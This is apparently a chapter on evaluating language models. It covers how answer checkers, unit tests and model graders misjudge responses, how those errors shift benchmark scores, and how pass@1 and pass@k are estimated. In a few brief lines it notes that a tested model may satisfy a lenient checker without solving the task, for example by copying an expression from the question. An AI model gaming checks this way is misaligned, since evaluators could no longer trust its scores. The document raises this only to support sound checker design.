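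### How often verifiers reject correct answers

Rule-based verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them, including Math-Verify, on responses to questions from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers each verifier accepted were correct (its precision), but the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average (their recall). Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four sets and below 60% on general science questions.

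Recall was also lower for stronger models. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models, and a larger share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more complicated and harder for a verifier to recognise. If a verifier accepts almost no wrong answers, the measured score is roughly the true score multiplied by recall. Suppose one model solves 80% of questions with a recall of 92%, and another solves 76% with a recall of 98%. The weaker model would score higher, at 74.5% compared with 73.6%.

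These figures come from training sets, which are often messier than benchmarks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. It also cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. Because the audit covered only rejected responses, this doesn't mean the verifier rejected 38.5% of all correct answers.

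Many of the differences are trivial. In one case from *TinyV* (2025), the reference was "f(x) = 2 x" and the model wrote "f(x)=2x". In another, the answers differed only by a plus sign before an infinity symbol. Math-Verify handles many such variations, but *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can fail on problems with several answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found the same weakness with answers that contain separate ranges or several valid tuples.

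#### Testing the verifier itself

Testers can measure these errors without running a model. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer was therefore an error, and nobody had to judge it by hand. The four verifier set-ups tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Two of the set-ups were configurations of Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

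A program that only tidies and compares text got the best result, while Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted 79.9% of the rewrites. The text program did better overall because about half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of these, compared with 4.4% for the text program. Math-Verify did better on rewritten square roots, rejecting 0.2% compared with 35.1% for the text program.

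Xin tested bare answers, and notes that real responses don't contain these rewrites in equal numbers. A model that finishes with a boxed answer usually puts the full stop outside the box, where it doesn't affect the check. The percentages therefore don't predict benchmark scores, but they show which kinds of answer each program can handle.

The simplest version of this test is to submit each reference answer as if a model had written it. Xin cites a Hugging Face figure that one test set-up accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. At that rate, a model that copied the answer key for MATH-500 would be marked wrong on about 30 questions.

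### Extracting the letter in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so conversion and comparison are easy. Extraction can still fail because a response may mention all four letters while working through the options. "A" is also an English word, and in a chemistry question "B" could be boron. Math-Verify's documentation on Ecosyste.ms warns that searching for letters alongside mathematical expressions will often pick up a stray letter.

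In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) used greedy decoding to run eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 5,700 general-knowledge questions. They extracted the answer letters first with search patterns such as "The answer is", then with xFinder, a language model trained for this task.

| Zero-shot prompt | Responses in which the patterns found no answer | Score with patterns | Score with xFinder |
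|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 5.5% | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| Asks for a chain of thought | 8.2% | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Asks for a fixed answer format | 0.6% | 57.7 | 58.0 |

The three prompts look equally good when the search patterns extract the answers, but with xFinder the chain-of-thought prompt scores 2.3 points higher than the fixed format, so the patterns hide a small benefit from reasoning. The difference is larger on science and mathematics questions, where the patterns find no answer in 11.3% of the chain-of-thought responses.

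Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off between making answers easy to mark and leaving the model free to reason. A prompt can reduce this trade-off by restricting only the last line, as in the mathematics instruction that asks for working followed by a boxed answer. Biderman and colleagues mention a stricter option called structured generation, in which the engine blocks any token that would break the required format. This makes extraction reliable, but it also removes the chain of thought if the format leaves no room for working.

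Language models also make mistakes when extracting answers. One response argued that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Human markers labelled responses like this as having no valid answer, but xFinder usually picks a letter anyway. When the researchers altered 1,000 responses so that the final answer contradicted the reasoning, the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. A rule that always takes the letter on the last line would also accept B in the figurine example, but testers can state the rule in advance and apply it the same way to every model.

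### Wrong answers that lenient rules accept

A more lenient verifier accepts more correct answers but can also accept wrong ones. One of the verifiers Xin tested accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. This tolerance is harmless on the AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but on a problem whose answer is in the tens of thousands, the verifier would accept a count that is off by one.

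Symbolic equivalence can be too lenient. One MATH question asks for the complete factorisation of 36 − 4x², and the reference is 4(3 − x)(3 + x). These are equal for every x, so a verifier that tests only whether their difference simplifies to zero would accept "36 − 4x²" copied from the question. To prevent similar copying, Math-Verify by default rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the reference is an interval such as (1, 2). Otherwise, a model could repeat an inequality from the question without solving it.

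Extra extraction passes can give credit to responses with conflicting answers. The two-pass version of Math-Verify in the scorer experiment gives credit if either pass finds the right answer, so a response with 12 in the box and 15 on the "Answer:" line would score 1 if the reference were either number. Such responses are probably rare, but a rule that picks one answer before comparing it with the reference avoids the problem.

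A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty working, as Qwen2-7B did on the karate classes question. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions across different models, datasets and decoding methods, so changing the temperature or the benchmark doesn't remove them.

### Whether the answer format should count

A strict verifier marks a correct answer wrong if its format is wrong. One argument for this is that the prompt specified the format, and following instructions is part of being useful. A program that reads the model's output may fail if the answer is in the wrong place. Strict rules are also easy to state and leave less room for accidental matches.

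Readers take a MATH-500 score as a measure of mathematical ability. Hugging Face gave this reason for replacing the leaderboard's old verifier. Requiring a single answer format also favours models trained on that format, just as using a single chat template does.

In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, asking for the answer either in a box or on an "Answer:" line. On MATH-500, scores were 20 to 42 points lower with the "Answer:" line. Leaving out the format instruction lowered scores by at most about 2 points, because the models used a box anyway.

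The verifier's failure to read the box explains only part of this drop. The table combines the results for MATH-500 and both years of the AIME.

| Model | Asked for a box | Asked for an "Answer:" line | Same responses, with correct boxed answers also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 35.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 48.4 | 51.1 |

Counting the boxed answers recovers 18 of the 39 lost points for the smaller model but fewer than 3 of the 28 for the larger one. Sang and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason less well. Another possible cause is that the researchers marked the "Answer:" responses by exact text comparison, which would have rejected some correct answers. But the 32B model fell from 20.8% to 5.6% on AIME 2025, where the answers are integers and exact comparison should reject few correct ones, so the instruction probably affected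 the reasoning too.

A more lenient verifier can't undo that kind of harm, because the response itself is wrong. Testers have to prevent it by asking for a format the models already handle well. A trial on a few dozen questions outside the benchmark should reveal a problem this large.

Counting format also makes it harder to interpret gains from training. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (2025) studied models trained on worked mathematics solutions and attributed most of their improvement to learning the expected format. A real increase in score after such training may therefore be weak evidence that the model has become better at mathematics.

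A mathematics benchmark is most informative when it reports problem-solving and format-following separately. Testers can accept any clearly stated final answer for the main score, and publish next to it the share of responses that followed the requested format. Both figures come from the same saved responses, so this takes no extra generation. However, if a problem asks for a particular form, such as a complete factorisation or a root in its simplest form, an equal but unsimplified expression doesn't answer the question.

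## Checking answers with unit tests and with model graders

Comparing answers by rule doesn't work for programs or free-form text. Evaluators check programs by running them on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. For free-form text, they often use a model grader, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer.

### Running a program against hidden tests

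The verifier first has to find the program in the response. The pattern that Artificial Analysis used for LiveCodeBench takes the text inside a code block labelled "python", so it finds nothing if the model leaves out the label. The verifier then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage the tester's computer. It gives the program inputs from tests hidden from the model and compares each output with the expected one. The program fails a test if its output is wrong, if it crashes or if it exceeds the time limit. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that a solution on HumanEval counts as correct only if it passes every test.

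Testers need a time limit because a faulty program may never stop. In programming contests, speed is also part of the task, but elsewhere a tight limit rejects correct programs. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised its limit for SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct code was failing. A time limit can also make results vary between runs, since a program that takes 58 seconds on an idle machine may take 65 on a busy one and fail a 60-second limit.

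### A wrong program that passes

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program did essentially this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line finds the shared elements and sorts them correctly. The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets don't keep their elements in order.

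| First list | Second list | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three rows are HumanEval tests, and the program passes them by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in a table with eight slots and places each whole number according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in order, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes out first. None of the three tests has 8 in both lists.

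Random tests easily miss a bug that affects few inputs. If a program is wrong on 5% of inputs, it has a 60% chance of passing 10 random tests and a 42% chance of passing 17, the average number per LiveCodeBench problem. Tests chosen to cover edge cases are more likely to catch such bugs.

### Adding tests to HumanEval

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to write more tests automatically. ChatGPT read each problem's reference solution and proposed difficult inputs. EvalPlus then made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It ran the reference solution on each input to get the expected outputs.

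The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original by the researchers' count. Across 26 models, the extra tests lowered pass@k by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. They also changed the ranking. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval, so the original, weaker tests had inflated some models' scores more than others.

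The models in that study are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, from September 2026, reports pass@1 on HumanEval+ with greedy decoding.

The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with an average of 16 tests per problem, which was about as effective as the full version. They kept tests that exercised different branches of the code, caught deliberately planted bugs, or caught wrong programs from other models.

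### Correct programs that fail

A test can also reject a correct program. Some problem descriptions leave out how to handle an unusual input, but a test may accept only one answer. For example, if the task is to find the most common word in a text and two words tie, a test that accepts only one of them will fail every program that returns the other. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. To avoid testing programs on invalid inputs, they wrote explicit conditions, such as "n must be greater than 0", and discarded generated inputs that broke them.

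Because a program has to pass every test, adding tests can only lower the number of programs accepted, both wrong and correct. If each test had an independent 0.1% chance of rejecting a given correct program, 10 tests would reject it 1% of the time and 764 tests would reject it 53% of the time. Bad tests probably cluster in a few badly worded problems, so fewer correct programs would be rejected than this suggests, but a large set of generated tests still needs careful checking.

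Developers are still correcting both kinds of error in newer benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 2.1 kept the same 89 tasks as its predecessor but fixed instructions and environments that had affected scores. Answers to CritPt problems include Python functions that a server runs on test cases. Its developers rewrote unclear problem statements for the second version. They then made the grading more robust in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model.

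FrontierCode 2.0 guards against accepting bad solutions. It asks for changes to real open-source projects, and a change can pass all its tests but still be one that the maintainers would refuse. Each change must therefore also meet a list of other criteria, some of which a language model judges, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. These revisions show that the faults were real, but they don't show how many marks the faults affected.

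### What a model grader sees and returns

A model grader usually receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a verdict. It only has to decide whether the two answers match, not solve the problem. It can therefore catch some matches that rule-based verifiers miss. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the question asks for an angle, the reference is π/4 and the model's answer is 45°. A program that compares the two as plain numbers would compare 0.785 with 45 and find no match, but a grader given the question can convert radians to degrees.

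Artificial Analysis publishes its grader prompts. For Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond, it uses the benchmark developers' prompt with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The grader must copy out the final answer, or write "None" if there isn't one, then explain any meaningful difference from the reference answer and end with "yes" or "no". It must not solve the problem or argue for another answer. It may accept numerical answers within "a small margin of error", but the prompt doesn't define that margin, so two graders could mark the same rounded answer differently.

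For AIME 2025, now retired from its tests, the company used a SymPy script with a model grader, Llama 3.3 70B, as a backup. The grader's prompt, originally from OpenAI, included the two expressions to compare but not the question, and instructed it to make trivial simplifications. In the prompt's worked examples, 3/2 matches 1.5, and 64 matches "64 square feet". But 649 doesn't match 3245/5, even though they are equal, because the division isn't trivial. Such a grader can't determine whether units matter or whether the question required a simplified form.

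Some developers train small models specifically for grading. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model returns "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid". The "invalid" label covers refusals, responses that are cut off or endlessly repetitive, and faulty questions. The training data included formulas rewritten in equivalent forms, and errors that human markers had found in other graders' work. Common errors included accepting an equivalent expression when the question asked for a simplified one, and requiring every answer in a list when any one would do.

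To test the graders, the team collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models, removed those on which several graders agreed, and had people mark many of the rest. On this set, the largest CompassVerifier was right 90.8% of the time, GPT-4.1 81.1% and GPT-4o 76.4%. The scores would be much higher on ordinary responses, because the team had removed the easy ones. The comparison also favours CompassVerifier, which was trained on data produced by the same process.

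A second test, on difficult cases that another group collected, gives a fairer comparison. The largest CompassVerifier scored 89.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8%. Switching to that group's grading prompt lowered CompassVerifier's score by 2.9 points and the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B by about 15. The grader's prompt is therefore part of the evaluation protocol, just as the tested model's prompt is.

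### Validating a grader against people

Testers validate a grader by having people mark a sample of responses and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. They should count the correct answers the grader rejects separately from the wrong answers it accepts, because overall agreement can hide a tendency to err in one direction.

Human markers also need rules. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people marked each response and a third reviewed the marks. They followed guidelines to treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer, and to mark a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different one. Their agreement scores were between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, so even a perfect grader would not match every human mark.

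Artificial Analysis chose GPT-5.6 Luna as a grader by comparing graders' verdicts with human judgments on Humanity's Last Exam and on a test of reading long documents. A grader validated on those may do badly on other answers, such as chemical formulas, so it needs a new check for each type of answer.

### Error rates of rules and graders

Huang and colleagues tested rule-based verifiers and model graders on the same responses from a DeepSeek distilled model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows error rates calculated from their precision and recall. The general-verifier and xVerify-3B are small models trained for grading, while Qwen2.5-7B is a general-purpose model. In the combined set-ups, the grader checks only the answers that Math-Verify rejected.

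| Checker | MATH: correct answers rejected | MATH: wrong answers among those accepted | Skywork-OR1: correct answers rejected | Skywork-OR1: wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 4.9% | 0.1% | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 2.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 1.2% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| general-verifier | 1.7% | 0.3% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

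The general-purpose grader was no better than the rules, while the trained graders rejected far fewer correct answers. Combining a trained grader with Math-Verify worked best. On Skywork-OR1, the harder of the two question sets, the combination rejected 2.4% of correct answers. If the two checkers' mistakes were independent, it would have rejected only about 0.5% (the product of their separate rates, 12.3% and 4.2%), so they often fail on the same answers.

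The comparison may favour xVerify because the reference verdicts came from GPT-4o and xVerify was trained to imitate GPT-4o's grading, according to the CompassVerifier paper.

Li and colleagues instead used human marks for 3,989 responses to university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. They published each grader's accuracy and recall, and about 45% of the responses were correct. These figures let us estimate how many wrong answers each grader accepted.

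| Grader, given the full response | Longest verdict allowed | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 4,000 tokens | 15% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,000 tokens | 6% | 11% |
| general-verifier | 4,000 tokens | 7% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 tokens | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 tokens | 6% | 25% |

The best graders made similar numbers of errors overall, but some tended to reject correct answers and others to accept wrong ones. xVerify-8B was strict, especially in mathematics, where it rejected 44% of correct answers. Qwen3-14B was more lenient. Changing only the length limit turned Qwen2.5-7B from a lenient grader into a strict one.

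The general-verifier did much worse here than in the test by Huang and colleagues. The questions here are harder and more varied, and Li and colleagues gave every grader the prompt written for xVerify, which may have disadvantaged the others. A grader's error rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

### How checking errors change a score

The effect of these errors on a benchmark score follows from simple counting. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly. The checker rejects a share $r$ of the correct answers, so the model gets credit for $a(1-r)$. It also accepts a share $f$ of the wrong answers, which adds $(1-a)f$. The measured score is

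$$S = a(1-r) + (1-a)f = f + a(1-r-f)$$

If $r$ and $f$ are the same for two models and $r + f$ is less than 1, the models stay in the same order, but the measured gap between them shrinks. With $r$ at 10% and $f$ at 5%, a true lead of 4 points is measured as 3.4.

The previous section's example showed that the order of two models can reverse if recall $r$ differs between them. The same can happen when the checker also accepts some wrong answers. Suppose models P and Q each answer 1,000 questions, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers from both. It rejects 10% of P's correct answers, perhaps because P writes them in unusual notation, but only 2.5% of Q's.

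| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 720 | 680 |
| Correct answers accepted | 648 | 663 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 16 |
| Measured score | 66.2% | 67.9% |

P is better by 4 points but appears worse by 1.7. Testers who know both error rates can recover the true accuracy by rearranging the formula:

$$a = \frac{S - f}{1 - r - f}$$

This gives (0.662 − 0.05)/0.85, or 72%, for P, but the error rates are estimates. If testers estimate $r$ by marking 200 of P's correct answers by hand, its standard error is about 2 points, which adds nearly 2 points of uncertainty to the corrected score. Improving the checker is usually better than correcting the score afterwards.

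For strong models, false rejections matter more than false acceptances. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly, rejecting 2% of its correct answers lowers its score by 1.9 points, while accepting 5% of its wrong ones raises it by only 0.15. On a very hard benchmark, false acceptances matter more. A model with a true accuracy of 5% would score almost 10% if the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones.

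This also explains why a high precision doesn't guarantee a low $f$. A checker that rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones has a precision of 99% when 90% of the answers are correct, but only 70% when 20% are correct. Huang and colleagues report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so their figures can't be compared directly with the table's estimates, based on Li and colleagues' data, of the share of wrong answers that are accepted.

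False acceptances also build up when a model gets credit for any one of several attempts. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that an incomplete verifier can let through more wrong answers as the number of samples grows. If $f$ is 5% and the checker's errors are independent, it has a 56% chance of accepting at least one of 16 wrong answers to a question.

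### Choosing a checker

| | Rules | Unit tests | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | few | many if the tests miss awkward cases | varies widely with the grader and subject |
| Correct answers rejected | many if the answers are complex | some if the task is unclear or the time limit tight | few with a good grader, many with a strict one |
| Repeatability | high with a fixed software version | high, except near time limits | lower, and changes with the grader's version |
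| Cost | almost nothing | computing time and a sandbox | one model call per response |
| Bias towards a model family | only through familiar formats | only through assumptions in the tests | possible |

Rules are the natural choice for AIME, where every answer is an integer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with 13 model graders and, in its training experiments, found that a strong grader became more important as answers became harder to verify. For mixed sets such as MATH-500, applying the rules first and sending only the rejected answers to a grader reduces the number of grader calls. The same procedure has to apply to every model in the comparison, because the second check would otherwise favour the models that get it.

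Model graders' verdicts are harder to reproduce because the graders are language models. The verdicts can vary even at temperature 0, and some testers use a higher temperature. The grader for HealthBench, OpenAI's test built on medical conversations, runs at 0.5. Commercial graders also go out of date. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna as its grader for Humanity's Last Exam. Scores from before and after such a change are comparable only if the new grader also marks the old responses. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight grader.

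A grader may also favour models from its own family. Artificial Analysis tries to reduce this bias in its test of office work by using three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to assess qualities that involve taste, such as depth of analysis. The company uses a single grader for HLE-Diamond, where reference answers leave less room for favouritism. But a grader might still interpret an ambiguous answer more generously if the answer's style is familiar. Testers can check for this by comparing the grader's error rates on hand-marked responses from several model families.

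Whatever the checker, a tested model may find a way to satisfy it without solving the task.

### Reading disputed marks

Testers can find most checking errors without rereading every response by running two different checkers, such as Math-Verify and a model grader, on all the responses and having a person read those where the verdicts differ. That person shouldn't know which model wrote a response or which checker accepted it.

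Testers who read only the disputed verdicts will miss errors that both checkers make, so they also need to read a random sample of the agreed verdicts. Suppose two checkers disagree on 40 of 1,000 responses, and testers settle all 40. If they then find one error in a random sample of 100 from the other 960, that group probably contains about 10 errors, although with a sample this small the true number could be several times higher. Testers should count errors separately for each model, because a difference in error rates can reverse a ranking.

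This reading also reveals mistakes in the benchmark. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys when it revised AA-LCR, its 100-question test of reading long documents. If strong models keep giving the same answer and it is marked wrong, the reference answer is worth rechecking.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government institutes), recommends keeping the grader's logs as well as the tested model's. With both, another laboratory can see why a response received no credit.

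## What pass@1 measures and how it is estimated

After the checker has marked every response to each question right or wrong, testers must combine the verdicts into a score. Most publish pass@1, but developers use that label for several different calculations. A model that leads on pass@1 can trail on other scores calculated from the same verdicts.

### Pass@1 and pass@k for one question

Suppose that a model with fixed settings has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly each time it generates a sample. Pass@1 for that question is $p$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Independent samples are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

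$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 30%, pass@5 is 83%. If $p$ is only 1%, pass@256 is still 92%. At large $k$, pass@$k$ therefore hardly distinguishes a question the model usually solves from one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its questions. Testers can't calculate it from the average pass@1, because it depends on how the successes are spread across the questions.

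### Estimating both from samples

Testers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ samples and count the correct ones, $c$. They could estimate pass@k by drawing exactly $k$ samples and checking whether any is correct, but that gives only a 0 or a 1 for each question and varies a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues drew more samples than $k$ and used them all:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

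Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ samples, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those choices that contain only wrong samples. The fraction is the share of choices with no correct sample, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one.

Suppose a model generates $n=10$ samples for a problem and $c=3$ are correct. For $k=1$, 7 of the 10 possible choices are wrong, so pass@1 is 30%. With $k=1$ the formula always reduces to $1-(n-c)/n = c/n$, the share of correct samples. For $k=5$, there are 252 possible sets of five samples and 21 contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is $1-21/252$, or about 92%.

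This is higher than the 83% that follows from a $p$ of exactly 30%, but 3 correct samples out of 10 don't establish that $p$ is 30%. If $p$ is 30%, some batches of 10 will contain no correct samples and others will contain 5 or 6. Averaged over all possible batches, the estimator gives 83.2%, the true value. It is unbiased because every choice of 5 samples is a set of 5 independent attempts.

Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ in the first formula consistently underestimates pass@k, as Chen and colleagues showed. For a batch with 3 correct samples it happens to give the correct value, 83.2%, but its average over all batches is only 76.0%. The underestimate shrinks as $n$ grows, so a laboratory that drew more samples would, on average, report a higher pass@k for the same model.

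Pass@1 doesn't have this problem, because both methods give $c/n$. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a coding benchmark, reports that StarCoder's developers drew 200 samples per problem from open models but 20 from models behind an API. The pass@1 scores estimate the same quantity in both cases, but the API models' scores are noisier.

### Three numbers published as pass@1

| What the testers run | What the score estimates | What happens if they repeat it |
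|---|---|---|
| One greedy response per question | the share of questions that the greedy response gets right | the score should stay the same, apart from rounding differences |
| One sampled response per question | the average success probability at the chosen settings | the score moves by chance |
| Many sampled responses per question, averaged | the same average success probability | the score moves much less |

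A single sampled run and an average over many runs both estimate the probability that a sampled answer is correct, but the average is more precise. A greedy score measures accuracy when decoding always picks the most likely next token. The greedy and sampled scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 differed by 11 points, and a developer could publish either as pass@1.

Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings behind published AIME 2024 scores. These eight models show the range.

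| Model | Temperature | Responses per question |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 0 | 1 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 0 | 1 |
| LIMR | 0.4 | 4 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 0.6 | 16 |
| Open-RS1 | 0.6 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.6 | 64 |
| s1.1-32B | 0 | 64 |

LIMO and Oat-Zero have greedy scores. So does s1.1, despite its 64 responses, because its developers also set the temperature to 0. The other five scores are averages over samples, but the temperature was not the same for all five. Since $p$ depends on the temperature, the scores for LIMR and DeepScaleR estimate success under different conditions.

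Some tables mix the two kinds of score in one column. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports greedy accuracy for most models, but uses the average over 20 responses for OpenAI's o1-mini because it had no temperature setting. A note under the table explains this, which is enough. A label such as "pass@1, mean of 64 samples at temperature 0.6" removes the ambiguity.

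### Other ways to score several responses

Pass@1 suits users who ask once and take the answer. Other measures suit users who generate several responses or need the model to get the same task right every time.

| Measure | When a question earns credit | Matching use |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | in proportion to the share of correct responses | asking once |
| Majority voting | the most common answer is correct | asking several times and submitting the most frequent answer |
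| Best-of-n | a selection rule picks a correct response | generating several responses and ranking them without an answer key |
| Pass@k | at least one of k responses is correct | generating several programs and testing each one |
| All k correct | every response is correct | running the same task repeatedly without supervision |
| G-Pass@k | at least a set share of k responses is correct | repeated use that tolerates some failures |

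Majority voting is harder to apply to code because it requires answers that a verifier can match with one another. Pass@k describes a real use only if someone can recognise the correct response among the k responses. Chen and colleagues liken it to best-of-n selection by an oracle that knows the unit tests.

G-Pass@k, which Liu and colleagues introduced, extends the counting argument to any threshold number of correct samples. In the batch with 3 correct samples out of 10, 126 of the 252 choices of 5 samples (50%) contain at least 2 correct ones, 21 (8.3%) contain all 3, and none contains 4 or 5. The shares for thresholds of 1 to 5 are 91.7%, 50%, 8.3%, 0% and 0%, which average 30%, the same as pass@1.

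In their study of test-time scaling (using more computation to answer each question), Hariri and colleagues show that pass@1 always equals the average, over every threshold j from 1 to k, of the probability that at least j of k sampled answers are correct. Pass@k is the lowest threshold, and "all k correct" is the highest. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore differ at every threshold, as long as the differences cancel in the average.

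Suppose two models each give five responses per question. Model A always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, while each of model B's responses has a 50% chance of being correct on every question.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| Majority vote of 5 | 50% | 50% to 84% |
| At least 4 of 5 correct | 50% | 19% |
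| All 5 correct | 50% | 3% |

Model B's voting score depends on whether its wrong answers match. The correct answer needs three votes to win if all the wrong answers to a question are the same, but only two if they are all different.

Model B is better for a programmer who can test five attempts, and model A is better for unsupervised work on tasks it is known to handle. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft testing guidance from a US standards agency, makes a similar point. Users can identify and guard against a model's failures if they occur on the same tasks every time, but not if they move from run to run. It adds that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work and too low when nobody does.

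Real models differ in the same way. Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on the hardest problems in MATH-500 and estimated how often, given 16 attempts at a problem, it would solve the problem at least 8 times, at least 12 times or all 16 times.

| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 54.8 | 43.3 | 28.0 |
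| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | 55.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.2 | 66.6 | 59.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 65.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 57.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Large differ by less than a point in greedy accuracy but by almost 18 points in how often they get all 16 attempts right. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model is also much more consistent than the 32-billion-parameter general model.

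These measures depend heavily on temperature. At temperature 0 all the responses should be the same, so pass@k, majority voting and "all k correct" would equal greedy accuracy. Raising the temperature varies the responses more, which tends to help pass@k and hurt consistency. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A developer who reports both from one set of samples has to use a temperature that isn't the best for at least one of them.

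### How much of pass@k a user can obtain

Hariri and colleagues collected 80 responses to each of 120 contest problems from each of 20 reasoning model configurations. The median pass@k rose from 56% at k = 1 to 82% at k = 80, while the median share of problems with all 80 responses correct was 15%. Most models therefore solved many problems only some of the time.

Finding the correct response without an answer key was much harder. The most accurate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, averaged 75.6% with one response and had a pass@80 of 91.7%. Majority voting over the 80 responses scored 78.3%, gaining less than 3 of the possible 16 points. Picking the response with the highest average log-probability per token scored 65.8%, which is lower than the single-response average.

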